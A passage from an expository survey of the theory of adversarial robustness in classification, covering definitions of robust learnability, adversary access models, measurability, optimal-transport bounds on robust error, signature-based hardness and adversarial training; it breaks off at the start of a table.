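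The other part of the definition describes tasks for which no efficient robust classifier exists. This version has no learner, so R can be any polynomial-size classifier, even one that takes unlimited time to find, and it may call the sampling oracle while it classifies. If P limits all of these classifiers to chance accuracy, it also limits every learned one, so this kind of hardness implies the other.

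Definition 4.5 introduces a norm and a budget but uses neither in its two conditions. Taken literally, the conditions allow a P that replaces every input with a string of zeros, which would make every task hard. Five of the theorems explicitly require $\tilde{x}$ to lie within the budget, but for three others the reader has to check the proof. In one proof, P overwrites a single bit, and in another it flips fewer bits than the budget allows. In the third, P adds random noise to every coordinate, and the cap on the noise is more than four times the budget. However, the noise exceeds the budget so rarely that truncating it would change the success rate only negligibly.

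### The order of the quantifiers

It helps to write the ball definition and the game side by side, with a third statement between them:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{no bad point:} \quad & \Pr_{x \leftarrow D_b}\bigl[\forall x' \in B(x,\varepsilon) : R(x') = b\bigr] \geq 0.99,\\
\text{no efficient attack:} \quad & \forall P : \ \Pr_{x \leftarrow D_b}\bigl[R(P(x)) = b\bigr] \geq 0.99,\\
\text{universal attack:} \quad & \exists P \ \forall R : \ \Pr\bigl[R(P(x)) = b\bigr] \leq \tfrac{1}{2} + \text{a negligible amount}.
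\end{aligned}$$

P ranges over efficient algorithms that stay within the budget, and R in the last line ranges over efficient classifiers. The first two lines describe a single classifier and must hold for both classes. P comes after R in the second line, so the designer of P may study R first, whereas in the last line P must work even against classifiers that nobody has built yet.

If R has no bad points, no efficient attack succeeds against it, because P can only output points in the ball. A universal attack succeeds against every efficient R, so if one exists, every efficient R has bad points around many inputs. For tasks that are merely hard to learn, this holds for every R that an efficient learner can output, but a robust classifier may still exist if no efficient learner can find it.

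Neither converse holds. For a counterexample to the first, let $f$ be a one-way function on $n$-bit strings, and let the attacker flip up to $n$ bits. Each input consists of the class bit, the bits of $f(w)$ for a random string $w$, and a block of $n$ zeros, with the class bit and every bit of $f(w)$ repeated $2n+1$ times. The classifier takes a majority vote over each set of copies, which $n$ flips cannot change. It then answers with the class bit, unless $f$ maps the final block to $f(w)$, in which case it gives the wrong answer. Every ball contains a bad point, because writing $w$ into the final block takes at most $n$ flips. But finding $w$, or any other string with the same value under $f$, means inverting $f$, which no efficient algorithm can do with more than a negligible chance of success. The classifier therefore withstands every efficient attack, even by an attacker who has its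 full code. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody that uses digital signatures to make the attacker's problem computationally hard.

For the other implication, let every input be a string of 100 equal bits, all 0 for class 0 and all 1 for class 1, and let the adversary flip one bit. Suppose that a classifier can read only one position. Whichever position $i$ it reads, there is a P that flips bit $i$ and makes it wrong on every input. A P that has to be fixed in advance flips each position with some probability, and these probabilities add up to at most 1. At least one of the hundred classifiers therefore errs on no more than 1% of the inputs. Every classifier in this class loses to some attack, but no attack beats them all. (A majority vote over all the bits would of course be robust.)

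### Why P must be efficient and universal

Degwekar and colleagues also consider a simpler definition of hardness, which requires only that a bad point exist in the ball for at least half of the inputs. They reject it because it ignores how hard such points are to find. They argue that there is no need to worry about bad points if nobody can find them efficiently.

They argue for universality on different grounds. The paper's main results are counterexamples, tasks on which robust classification fails for computational reasons. A counterexample is more convincing if one simple attack defeats every classifier than if each classifier has its own weakness that takes separate effort to find.

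The authors admit that requiring a universal P restricts their converse theorem, which derives one-way functions from any task that has a robust classifier but is hard to learn robustly. The theorem does not apply to a task on which every learned classifier can be attacked but no single P works against all of them. This restriction matters because many practical attacks use detailed knowledge of one network. According to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), most of the literature in 2017 and 2018 assumed an attacker with very extensive knowledge of the system.

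Degwekar and colleagues describe a weaker definition that would cover such attacks. Under this definition, P may query both R and the sampling oracle, and must cause an error on at least 40% of inputs. They did not know in 2019 whether hardness in this sense also yields one-way functions, but they can recover part of the universality. They say standard arguments give, for every time limit $T$, a single algorithm $P_T$ that runs in time polynomial in $T$ and finds adversarial examples for all classifiers with running time up to $T$.

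The argument treats the contest as a zero-sum game in which one player picks P, the other picks R, and both may choose at random. If every random mixture of classifiers loses to some P, then by the min-max theorem a single random mixture of attacks does well against every classifier. An attack in this mixture may have to contain a copy of the classifiers it was designed to beat, so $P_T$ can take longer to run than they do. A classifier with a running time above $T$ may withstand $P_T$, and the attack that defeats it may be slower still. This guarantee is too weak for a one-way function, which must be computable within one fixed polynomial time yet hard for every efficient algorithm to invert.

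The min-max argument does not turn the attacks on the one-position classifiers into a universal attack, because a random mixture of those classifiers resists attack. If the classifier picks a new position at random for every input, an attacker who cannot predict the choice succeeds 1% of the time, even if P was designed for that classifier.

### What the sampling oracle adds

The perturbation algorithms that Degwekar and colleagues construct never call the sampling oracle. Some of their tasks put the class in the first bit of every input and hide it cryptographically in the rest. The perturbation algorithm P sets the first bit to 0, so any classifier then has to solve the cryptographic problem. In their other tasks, the strings of each class follow a system of linear equations, up to a known shift for class 1. A learner can recover the equations from clean examples, but P flips random bits,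 and under standard assumptions no efficient learner can then tell the classes apart. Both methods work because Degwekar and colleagues designed the tasks. The position of the bit that gives the class, or the right amount of noise, is the same for every task in the family, so they can write it into P in advance.

The oracle is useful when the vulnerable part of the input differs from task to task. Suppose that the sampler puts the class in one position $j$ of a 100-bit string and fills the other 99 positions with random bits, and that P may again flip one bit. A single input contains no information about $j$, so without the oracle P picks the right position 1% of the time, and a classifier that has learned $j$ succeeds on at least 99% of inputs. With 20 labelled examples from the oracle, P can look for the position that always matches the class. A wrong position passes this test with probability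 $2^{-20}$, so P finds $j$ more than 99.9% of the time and sets that bit to 0. Every classifier must then guess, because nothing else in the string depends on the class.

A more general idea is to draw samples of the other class and move $x$ towards the nearest one. P does not receive the class of $x$, but on tasks that are easy to classify it can first use the oracle to train an ordinary classifier and work out the class. On the interval $[-1, 1]$ from the last section, this attack is as good as any. The nearest example of the other class lies just across 0, so a step of 0.1 towards it crosses the boundary for almost every input within 0.1 of 0.

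The attack is much worse in high dimensions. For example, two normal distributions in 3072 dimensions, the number of colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, might have standard deviation 1 in every direction and means 6 apart. The best ordinary classifier assigns each point to the nearer mean. The perturbation budget is 3 in the Euclidean norm, half the distance between the means.

| Change to the input | Calls the oracle? | Average movement towards the other mean | Success rate of the best ordinary classifier |
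|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0 | 99.87% |
| Random noise of length 3 | no | 0 | 99.86% |
| 3 towards the nearest of 1,000 examples of the other class | yes | 0.23 | 99.8% |
| 3 along the line between two class averages, from 10,000 examples each | yes | 2.97 | 51% |

The nearest of 1,000 examples is about 76 away from $x$. Nearly all of that distance comes from random differences unrelated to the class, so the attack wastes more than 90% of its budget. Averaging removes these differences and leaves the direction that separates the classes. Given the exact means, P could shift each class by 3 to the midpoint between them, where the two distributions almost coincide. No classifier could then be right more than about 50.1% of the time. If the means differed in only one coordinate, and the designer of P knew which one and where the midpoint was, P could do the same without samples by shifting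 that coordinate by 3 toward the midpoint.

With a sampling oracle, P can also train its own classifier, look for bad points of that classifier, and test whether R errs on them too. Whether this attack works depends on how similar the two classifiers are. On the task with the hidden position $j$, every accurate classifier has to rely on the same bit, so the attack carries over to R. On the strings of 100 equal bits, P's one-position classifier reads a different position from R's 99 times out of 100, and in those cases the attack fails.

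The hardness theorems of Degwekar and colleagues therefore don't require P to have the oracle. The oracle matters for the converse theorem, which assumes that some P exists and so applies to more tasks if P is allowed to be more powerful.

### What the adversary can reach

Definition 4.5 gives the adversary access to the data but not the classifier, and other definitions give it less or more access. To show the differences, we compare two classifiers on the strings of 100 equal bits. One picks its position at random once, during training, and the other picks a new position for every input. The figures are the share of inputs on which the best attack succeeds, averaged over the random choices.

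| What the adversary can reach | Position fixed in training | New position for every input |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the input $x$ | 1% | 1% |
| The data, through a sampling oracle | 1% | 1% |
| Answers of the classifier to queries | 100% | 1% |
| The classifier's code, without its random bits | 100% | 1% |
| Everything, including the random bits | 100% | 100% |

The adversary can find a fixed position using only queries. It submits a string with ones in half of the positions and zeros in the rest, and the answer reveals which half contains the position. Seven such queries identify the position. The submitted strings need not be close to any real input, since the budget limits only the final change to $x$.

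A classifier's code can reveal more than queries do. Suppose a classifier errs only when a certain 64-bit block of the input matches a password. An adversary limited to queries would need around $10^{19}$ attempts to guess the password, but one with the code can read it there.

In the study of randomised algorithms, an adversary that knows the code but has to choose its input without seeing the random bits is called oblivious. For a classifier $R_r$ with random bits $r$, the errors that an oblivious adversary and a fully informed one can cause are

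$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in B(x,\varepsilon)} \Pr_r\bigl[R_r(x') \neq b\bigr]\Bigr] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_r\Bigl[\Pr_{x}\bigl[\exists\, x' \in B(x,\varepsilon) : R_r(x') \neq b\bigr]\Bigr].$$

In the first expression, the same point $x'$ has to work for all values of $r$, while in the second $x'$ may depend on $r$. The first is therefore never larger than the second. On the 100-bit strings, the first is 0.01 and the second is 1. If the classifier uses no random bits, they are equal. A claim about the average error of a randomised classifier is ambiguous unless it specifies which of these averages is used.

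Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, use the second kind of average. They randomly cut the input space into cells. Within each cell, the new classifier returns the answer that an existing accurate classifier gives most often on data from that cell. In their setting it is the defender who has a sampling oracle, which returns unlabelled examples for this vote. An adversary that knows the cell boundaries can push a nearby input across one. Głuch and Urbanke account for this in their bound on the robust error, and average over the random cuts only afterwards.

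The rows of the access table form a single ranking only if each row includes everything above it. In practice, an attacker may have a stolen network but no data, or data but no network. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore replace the single ranking with four categories of information: the model, the data, the training process and the defences. They represent each piece of information as an oracle and rank one oracle above another, roughly, if an efficient algorithm can compute the second's output from the first's. A network's parameters rank above its numerical scores, because anyone with the parameters can run the network, and the scores rank above the labels alone. The data category lists the training set and fresh examples from the same distribution separately, and the sampling oracle corresponds most closely to the fresh examples. Fenaux and Kerschbaum also record how many queries the attacker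 has left, whereas in Definition 4.5 only the polynomial running time limits the number of calls.

Their survey of published attacks confirmed that information about the model affects success disproportionately. But they found that attackers without access to the model can make up most of the disadvantage if they know enough about the training data or process. Access to data alone therefore helps an attacker more against real image classifiers than on the strings of equal bits.

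### Strongly and weakly robust learning

In the setting of Döttling and colleagues, a generator draws a secret state, such as a set of encryption keys, and anyone with this state can produce inputs of either class. A learner receives labelled examples and outputs a classifier R. The adversary A receives an input $x$ and may query R as often as its running time allows, so it can test candidate changes before choosing one. Their definition includes the budget in the description of the adversary, unlike Definition 4.5. They scale the metric so that the budget is 1 and require the distance between $x$ and the output of A to be strictly less than 1, which corresponds to an open ball.

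They define two kinds of robust learning. In the strong version, A receives the secret state and the true class $b$ in addition to $x$. This is at least as useful as a sampling oracle, because A can generate any examples it wants. R has to keep an advantage of at least $\alpha$ over guessing,

$$\Pr\bigl[R(A^{R}(\text{state}, b, x)) = b\bigr] - \tfrac{1}{2} \geq \alpha,$$

against every efficient A within the budget. The superscript marks the access to R. For each A, the condition may fail only with a small probability over the draw of the secret state and the training. An ε-robust classifier for the corresponding ball meets the condition with $\alpha = 0.49$. "Strong" refers to the power of the adversary rather than to the accuracy of R. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a classifier that is right on 51% of perturbed inputs is strongly robust.

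Under the weak version, it is not enough for the adversary to spoil R's accuracy. It has to make R treat perturbed inputs of one class like genuine inputs of the other. R is weakly robust if it is an accurate classifier on genuine inputs and, for both classes $b$ and every efficient A,

$$\Bigl|\Pr_{x \leftarrow D_b}\bigl[R(x) = b\bigr] - \Pr_{x \leftarrow D_{1-b}}\bigl[R(A^{R}(x)) = b\bigr]\Bigr| > \gamma,$$

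again with a small probability of failure over the task and the training. R's own answers must therefore distinguish genuine inputs of class $b$ from inputs that A has made to resemble them. The formal statement does not repeat the budget, but the notion makes little sense without one.

Suppose R is right on 99% of genuine inputs from each class, and the best attack reduces this to 50%. Its advantage is then 0, so it is not strongly robust. But it answers 1 on 99% of genuine inputs from class 1 and on only 50% of perturbed inputs from class 0. The difference is 0.49, and it is the same with the classes exchanged, so R is weakly robust for any $\gamma$ below 0.49. To break weak robustness, an attacker would have to raise R's error rate on perturbed inputs from 50% to nearly 99% for at least one class.

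Strong robustness implies weak robustness. The strong adversary receives the true class, so it can leave inputs of class $b$ alone and attack only the others. Let $g$ be R's error rate on the untouched inputs and $e$ its error rate on the attacked ones. An advantage of $\alpha$ means $g + e \leq 1 - 2\alpha$, so the difference in the weak definition, $(1 - g) - e$, is at least $2\alpha$.

Because the weak definition uses an absolute value, an attack that fools R very often can produce a difference large enough to pass the test. R can still fail, because the definition covers every efficient A. Suppose R is right on 80% of genuine inputs and $\gamma = 0.1$. An attack that fools R every time gives a difference of 0.2, which passes. But if A attacks only a random three-quarters of the inputs, R answers $b$ on 80% of the inputs from the other class, so the difference is 0 and R fails.

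In the overview of their appendix, Döttling and colleagues informally connect weak robustness with classifiers that can flag an input as an outlier, and they say the attacker succeeds if she reliably triggers the flag. Under the formal definition she would fail, because the flag would distinguish perturbed inputs from genuine ones.

Döttling and colleagues prove their possibility result for strong robustness and their impossibility result for weak robustness. On the task they construct, a small classifier can be strongly robust if its learner knows the metric in advance, but no small classifier is even weakly robust if the adversary picks the metric after training. Degwekar and colleagues pair their definitions in the same way. To show that a robust classifier exists, they require it to be correct on the whole ball. To show that no robust classifier is efficient or learnable, they need only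 a single perturbation algorithm P that never queries the classifier. The attack of Döttling and colleagues needs more access, since it generates fresh inputs of both classes and queries the classifier to find which parts of an input affect its answers.

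## A map that moves points compared with a ball around each point

A perturbation algorithm has to output one particular point for each input, whereas the ball definition only asks whether a bad point exists. For an adversary that knows the classifier R and has unlimited time, the two should amount to the same thing. Let a map $T$ send each input $x$ to a bad point in its ball if there is one, and leave $x$ where it is otherwise. R then errs on $T(x)$ exactly when the ball around $x$ contains a bad point. No map within the budget can do better, since $T(x)$ always lies in the ball. So for each class $b$,

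$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow D_b}\bigl[\exists\, x' \in B(x,\varepsilon) : R(x') \neq b\bigr] = \max_{T}\ \Pr_{x \leftarrow D_b}\bigl[R(T(x)) \neq b\bigr],$$

where $T$ ranges over the maps that move no point by more than ε. The adversary may use a different map for each class.

This proof is complete if there are finitely many inputs. In a continuous space, defining $T$ requires infinitely many choices at once, and the probabilities on both sides of the equation must be well defined.

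### Choosing a bad point in every ball

The uniform distribution on an interval does not assign a probability to every subset of the interval. Mathematicians usually work with the Borel sets, which one can build from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A map is measurable if, for every Borel set, the set of inputs it sends there has a probability.

A careless choice of bad points can make $T$ non-measurable. Suppose that $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$ and R is wrong everywhere. Let $T$ move $x$ up by 0.1 if $x$ belongs to some non-measurable set, and down by 0.1 otherwise. Every output is a bad point, but the attacked inputs have no distribution, and the error of a second classifier on them may be undefined. In this example, $T$ can move every input up instead. In general, one needs a theorem that a measurable choice exists.

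The left side of the equation can fail as well. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) gives an example in three dimensions with the Euclidean norm. It uses a Borel set $S$ in a flat square whose projection onto one axis is not Borel. Such sets exist, but are unlikely to arise by accident. Each point of $S$ is raised vertically onto a half-cylinder of radius ε around that axis, and R errs exactly on the raised points, which form a Borel set. Each raised point is at distance ε from the axis point with the same first coordinate and farther from every other axis point. The vulnerable inputs on the axis are therefore exactly the points in the projection of $S$, so the set of all vulnerable inputs is not Borel.

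Extending each distribution to slightly more sets fixes this. For any distribution, the shadow of a Borel set lies between two Borel sets of equal probability, so it can be assigned that probability. With this extension, Pydi and Jog prove that the ball risk exists for every classifier that outputs 1 on a Borel set and 0 elsewhere. A measurable-selection theorem then gives a measurable map that picks a bad point from every ball that contains one, so the equation above holds and this map attains the maximum.

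They also state that in ordinary $d$-dimensional space the ball risk is defined for all Lebesgue-measurable regions, a larger family that includes every subset of a set with zero volume. This result requires distributions with densities. For example, suppose R errs on a subset of a line in the plane, and the length of that subset is undefined. If the inputs are uniform on a segment of a parallel line at distance ε, the vulnerable inputs form a copy of that subset, so their probability is undefined too. With densities, it also doesn't matter whether "vulnerable" means that the ball contains a bad point or that the distance to the nearest bad points is at most ε, because the points at distance exactly ε from any given set have total volume zero.

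Measurability isn't a problem for an actual neural network, whose scores are continuous functions of the input, but it matters for proofs. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Tu, Zhang and Tao, 2018) defines the adversary's map as sending each input to the point in its ball with the largest loss, and assumes without proof that this map is measurable.

A ball may also contain no point where the loss is highest. For example, the loss could rise towards 1 as $x'$ approaches some point and drop to 0 at that point. Maps can then get arbitrarily close to the worst-case loss, but none reaches it. Pydi and Jog rule this out by assuming that the loss is upper semicontinuous, which means that the loss at a point is never lower than the limit of the losses along a sequence approaching it.

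### Moving whole distributions

An adversary can also change the distributions $D_0$ and $D_1$ directly. The infinity-Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest δ for which one can rearrange the probability mass of the first into the second without moving any of it farther than δ. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) formally defines two distributions as within ε of each other if there is a joint distribution of pairs $(x, x')$ such that $x$ follows the first distribution, $x'$ follows the second, and $\|x - x'\| \leq \varepsilon$ with probability 1.

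Such a rearrangement can split sand that lies at a single point, whereas a map must send all of it to the same place. If half of the sand lies at 0, for example, the rearrangement can send one part to −0.5 and the other to 0.5. Splitting doesn't help against a known classifier, because the adversary can send everything to whichever destination is worse for R. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, had already matched this adversary with one that perturbs each input at random within its ball. Their 2022 paper adds the ball and the deterministic map to the comparison. For right-or-wrong answers, the ball, the best map and the worst distribution within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε all give the same risk if R's decision region is a Borel set. For other losses, Pydi and Jog prove that the ball and the worst distribution give the same risk for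 every Borel-measurable loss and some slightly less regular ones. If the loss is upper semicontinuous, both kinds of map give that risk too.

The equality depends on limiting the longest move. The more common 1-Wasserstein distance limits the average move. If $D_0$ is uniform on the points 0 and 3 and the budget is 0.5, the average limit lets the adversary leave 3 alone and move 0 to 1, which is outside the ball of radius 0.5 around 0. Tu and colleagues replace the ball with the larger set of distributions that the average limit allows, because this set has a convenient dual formula. Their upper bounds on the robust error are valid, but they cover a stronger adversary than the one in the ball definition.

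### The lowest robust error any classifier can reach

So far, R was fixed. Suppose now that the two classes are equally common and that the designer may choose any classifier. If an input of class 0 and an input of class 1 are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, the balls around them both contain the midpoint, so every classifier fails on at least one of the two inputs. If a share $m$ of each class can be paired off in this way, the robust error of every classifier is at least $m/2$.

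This bound is exact. For equal priors,

$$\min_R\ (\text{robust error of } R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\pi}\ \Pr_{(x_0,x_1) \leftarrow \pi}\bigl[\|x_0 - x_1\| \leq 2\varepsilon\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ ranges over the joint distributions whose first component follows $D_0$ and whose second follows $D_1$. Pydi and Jog derived the formula in their earlier paper, and they credit Bhagoji and colleagues with a similar result.

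For finitely many inputs of equal weight, the converse follows from a theorem of Dénes Kőnig. We draw a line between every two inputs of opposite class that are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Kőnig proved that the largest number of lines with no shared endpoints equals the smallest number of inputs whose deletion removes every line. After we delete those inputs, the two classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, so by the separation condition some classifier labels all the remaining balls correctly. It fails at most on the deleted inputs, one for each pair. Pydi and Jog use linear-programming duality to extend the argument to finite distributions with unequal weights, and then take a limit to reach general distributions. If one class is more common than the other, the lowest robust error is the largest total weight that can be paired off.

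For example, let $D_0$ be uniform on {0, 3} and $D_1$ uniform on {1, 5}, with equal priors and ε = 0.5. Each of the four points has weight 1/4. The only points of opposite class at most 2ε = 1 apart are 0 and 1, so the largest matching has weight 1/4, and no classifier has a robust error below 1/4. The classifier that outputs 1 for inputs above 4 and 0 otherwise has a robust error of exactly 1/4, since it fails only on the input 1.

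A continuous example has two classes that follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means −1 and +1. The ordinary error is 16%. An adversary with a budget of 0.5 shifts each class towards the other, moving the means to −0.5 and +0.5, and the lowest robust error is 31%. At a budget of 1, the shifted distributions coincide and the lowest robust error is 50%. Frank notes that a classifier that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1 are then both optimal.

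The same calculation works on a data set, with the images as the points to be matched. Pydi and Jog did this for CIFAR-10, MNIST and two other image data sets and obtained non-zero values, which no choice of network or training method can reduce.

The lower bound relies on midpoints. The 2022 paper states the formula for general spaces and requires midpoints only for its later theorems, but the formula can fail without them. It fails in the earlier example of a space without midpoints, bit strings in the infinity norm with a budget of 0.6. The formula gives a robust error of 1/2 there, although robust classification is no harder than ordinary classification. This problem does not arise for Hamming distance with a whole number of flips.

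### One map against every classifier

In the four-point example, the adversary does not need to know R. Let $T$ move 0 and 1 to 0.5 and leave 3 and 5 in place. Half of the attacked inputs are then at 0.5, and these come equally often from each class. Every classifier therefore errs on half of the inputs at 0.5, and so on at least 1/4 of all inputs.

| Points at which R answers 1 | Ordinary error | Error under the fixed map | Robust error |
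|---|---|---|---|
| above 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.75 to 2, and above 4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 to 1.1, and 4.9 to 5.1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| everywhere | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The third classifier has a robust error of 1/2 because an attacker who knows it can also move 5 to a bad point. The fixed map does not move 5 and causes only half as many errors. Against every classifier, a universal map causes an error rate at least as high as the lowest robust error any classifier can reach, but it can miss some errors that an attacker who knows the classifier could cause.

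The same construction works in general. Take the best matching, move both members of each close pair to their midpoint, and leave the rest in place. The two attacked distributions then coincide on at least a share $m$ of their weight, so no classifier can have an error below $m/2$ on them. This gives the minimax theorem,

$$\max_{D_0',\,D_1'}\ \min_R\ \text{err}(R; D_0', D_1') = \min_R\ \max_{D_0',\,D_1'}\ \text{err}(R; D_0', D_1'),$$

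where err is the ordinary error and $D_0'$ and $D_1'$ range over the distributions within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of $D_0$ and $D_1$. On the left, the adversary commits itself first. For an unlimited adversary, then, the order of the quantifiers makes no difference to the value.

Pydi and Jog prove the equality in $d$-dimensional space with any norm, where a best classifier and a worst pair of distributions both exist. They also prove it in other complete, separable spaces with midpoints, but in those spaces they do not guarantee a best classifier, and they guarantee a worst pair only when the classes are equally common. Frank states the $d$-dimensional theorem for arbitrary class frequencies, and a best classifier and a worst pair exist there too.

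The adversary in this theorem may randomize, and sometimes it must. Let all of $D_0$ be at 0 and let $D_1$ be uniform on {−1, 1}, with ε = 0.5. Every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2. To force that error with one strategy that works against every classifier, the adversary must send 0 to −0.5 or 0.5 with probability 1/2 each, while moving −1 to −0.5 and 1 to 0.5. A deterministic map sends 0 to a single point and can guarantee an error of no more than 1/4.

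The adversary may also use the true class of the input. Let $D_0$ be uniform on {0, 1} and $D_1$ uniform on {1, 2}, again with ε = 0.5. If the adversary moves class 0 up by 0.5 and class 1 down by 0.5, both become uniform on {0.5, 1.5}, and no classifier can do better than chance. An adversary that sees only $x$ must treat the input 1 the same way for both classes, and can guarantee an error of only 1/4. The theorem still applies to an unlimited version of the perturbation algorithm P if each input belongs to only one class, since P can then determine the class from $x$.

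Finally, the theorem lets R range over all classifiers. It does not apply to a set as restricted as the hundred classifiers that each read one position of a 100-bit string, where a different attack defeats each classifier but no single attack defeats them all. When every classifier is available, making R random does not help the defender, because the universal adversary causes an error of at least $m/2$ for each value of R's random bits, and therefore on average.

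### Bad points that no efficient algorithm finds

The results above let the adversary search every ball completely and match exponentially many inputs. An efficient adversary can do neither in general.

For some distributions, the limit gives no real protection. By the hypercube theorem and its extensions, a classifier with a constant error rate on inputs with $n$ independent coordinates has bad points within a constant multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ changes of almost every input. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can find such points with a number of changes of the same order. The algorithm adapts an attack on protocols in which several parties jointly toss a coin, and needs only fresh inputs and query access to R and the true labelling function. The result bounds the number of changed coordinates,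 so for inputs with continuous values it does not bound the Euclidean length of the change.

In 2019, Sanjam Garg, Somesh Jha, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody used digital signatures to construct tasks on which the limit does help. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret key can compute a short signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. No efficient algorithm without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new message, even given signatures for many others.

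In one example task, each input consists of a random string $w$ of a million bits and a 512-bit signature for $w$. The class depends on $w$ alone, and an ordinary classifier $h$ misclassifies 1% of strings. R checks the signature with the public key. If the signature is valid, R outputs $h(w)$, and otherwise it raises an alarm.

By the hypercube theorem, 99% of strings are within about 2,340 flips of some $w'$ on which $h$ errs. Replacing the signature takes at most 512 more. An unlimited adversary with a budget of 2,852 flips, less than 0.3% of the input, can therefore make R err on 99% of inputs without raising an alarm. The perturbed input is also a genuine input with its own true class, and R gets that class wrong.

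An efficient adversary may well find a suitable $w'$, but it would have to forge a signature for it. Signed examples from the sampling oracle don't help, because two random strings of this length differ in about half their positions, far more than the adversary is allowed to change. R's code doesn't help either, since it contains only the public key. If the adversary changes only the signature, R still outputs $h(w)$ or raises the alarm. Undetected errors therefore stay at about 1%.

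This all assumes that the signature scheme is secure. Cryptographers can build secure schemes from any one-way function, so the task rests on the same unproven assumption as pseudorandom generators. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If P equalled NP, every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly could also be solved quickly, so an efficient adversary could find a bad point whenever one existed, provided it could recognise one quickly. Garg and colleagues proved the stronger statement that a separation of this kind requires problems in NP that are hard on average.

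The alarm also weakens the guarantee, because an attacker can set it off by flipping one bit of the signature. An alarm is not the right class, so R does not meet the definitions of robustness given earlier. Someone must also sign every genuine input before an attacker can alter it, and nobody signs the scene in front of a camera. The task with the one-way function in the previous section needs no alarm, but its bad points come from a defect that the designer could remove. In all these tasks the hardness protects the classifier, whereas in the tasks of Degwekar and colleagues it hinders the learner.

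### Adversaries that choose a distribution

A random adversary gains nothing against a known classifier if it can still choose any point of the ball. It becomes weaker if it must choose among distributions that are spread out. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, give each input $x$ a family $\mathcal{Q}(x)$ of distributions over perturbed inputs. The adversary picks one member $q$ of the family, and chance then picks the point. The loss of R is

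$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}(x)}\ \Pr_{z \leftarrow q}\bigl[R(z) \neq y\bigr]\Bigr].$$

If the family consists of point masses, one at each point of the ball, this quantity is the robust error. If the family contains a single noise distribution, the quantity is the average-case measure that Wang and colleagues prefer for problems without an attacker.

Intermediate families of perturbations give losses between the loss under uniform noise and the robust error. Take the earlier task with $x$ uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the perfect threshold at 0 and a budget of 0.1. Uniform noise over the whole ball gives a loss of 0.025. If the adversary may choose the left or right half of the ball, with noise uniform over that half, the loss is 0.05. With ten equal pieces to choose from, the loss is 0.09, and it approaches the robust error of 0.1 as the pieces shrink.

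Ahmadi and colleagues had two kinds of defence in mind. One rounds the input to a limited set of values, which leaves the adversary with fewer distinct choices. The other, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a majority vote over the answers. Smoothing works because a small shift of the input barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in every coordinate and the adversary moves the image by 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, the move changes the probability of any event by at most 0.38. So if R errs on 5% of the noisy copies of the original image, it errs on at most 43% of the noisy copies of the attacked one, and the majority vote is still right.

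A limited family also makes learning easier to analyse. If each input has at most $k$ distributions and the learner can draw perturbed inputs from each of them, the number of training inputs that guarantees an accurate estimate of the loss grows only with the logarithm of $k$. It also grows with the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the available classifiers can label in every possible way.

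### Maps in adversarial training

Adversarial training normally attacks each training example separately, by following the gradient of the loss uphill from that example. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, treat these separate attacks as one map instead. Their adversary has no hard budget. It pays a penalty proportional to the squared Euclidean length of each move, and it maximises

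$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss}(T(x)) - \lambda\,\|T(x) - x\|_2^2\bigr]$$

over all measurable maps $T$. As with the ball, a measurable selection shows that the best map gives the same value as the best point for each input separately.

If a map is optimal, swapping the destinations of two inputs of the same class can't shorten the total squared distance. The swap leaves the total loss unchanged, so a shorter distance would make the new map better. The same holds for longer cycles of exchanges, and mathematicians call a map with this property cyclically monotone. The property is hard to see when each input is treated as a separate problem.

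Gradient attacks run separately on each input often lack this property because they stop at different local maxima. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, the inputs (−1, 1) and (1, −1) end up at about (2.17, 1.98) and (−3.96, −2.00). Swapping the destinations would reduce the total squared distance from 36.6 to 28.0.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore trained the classifier together with a neural network that can only represent cyclically monotone maps. On CIFAR-10 with the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5, the classifier labelled 57.7% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 50.3% after standard adversarial training. When they used an unconstrained network as the map and trained it the same way, accuracy was only 44.3%, which suggests that the constraint accounts for much of the gain.

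The swap argument does not work for a ball. With a hard budget of 1, a swap could replace two moves of length 1 with moves of 0.1 and 1.3. The total squared distance falls from 2 to 1.7, but the second move exceeds the budget. The adversary also gains nothing under a hard budget by reaching a bad point by a shorter route. The minimax result differs too. Pydi and Jog point out that the game with a hard budget has an equilibrium in $d$-dimensional space, whereas Pinot and colleagues proved in 2020 that a game with a penalised adversary has none.

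## Tasks that are easy to classify and hard to classify robustly

Limits on efficient computation protected the classifier in the tasks with digital signatures, but they can also prevent the defender from classifying robustly, even on tasks where ordinary classification is trivial.

### Five possible situations

Bubeck and colleagues wanted to explain why every known image classifier was vulnerable, and they listed four mutually exclusive explanations. In a follow-up paper they added a case they had missed, in which a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. Degwekar and colleagues arranged the resulting five situations in order:

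| Situation | Does a robust classifier exist? | Does an efficient one exist? | Are few examples enough? | Can efficient training find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
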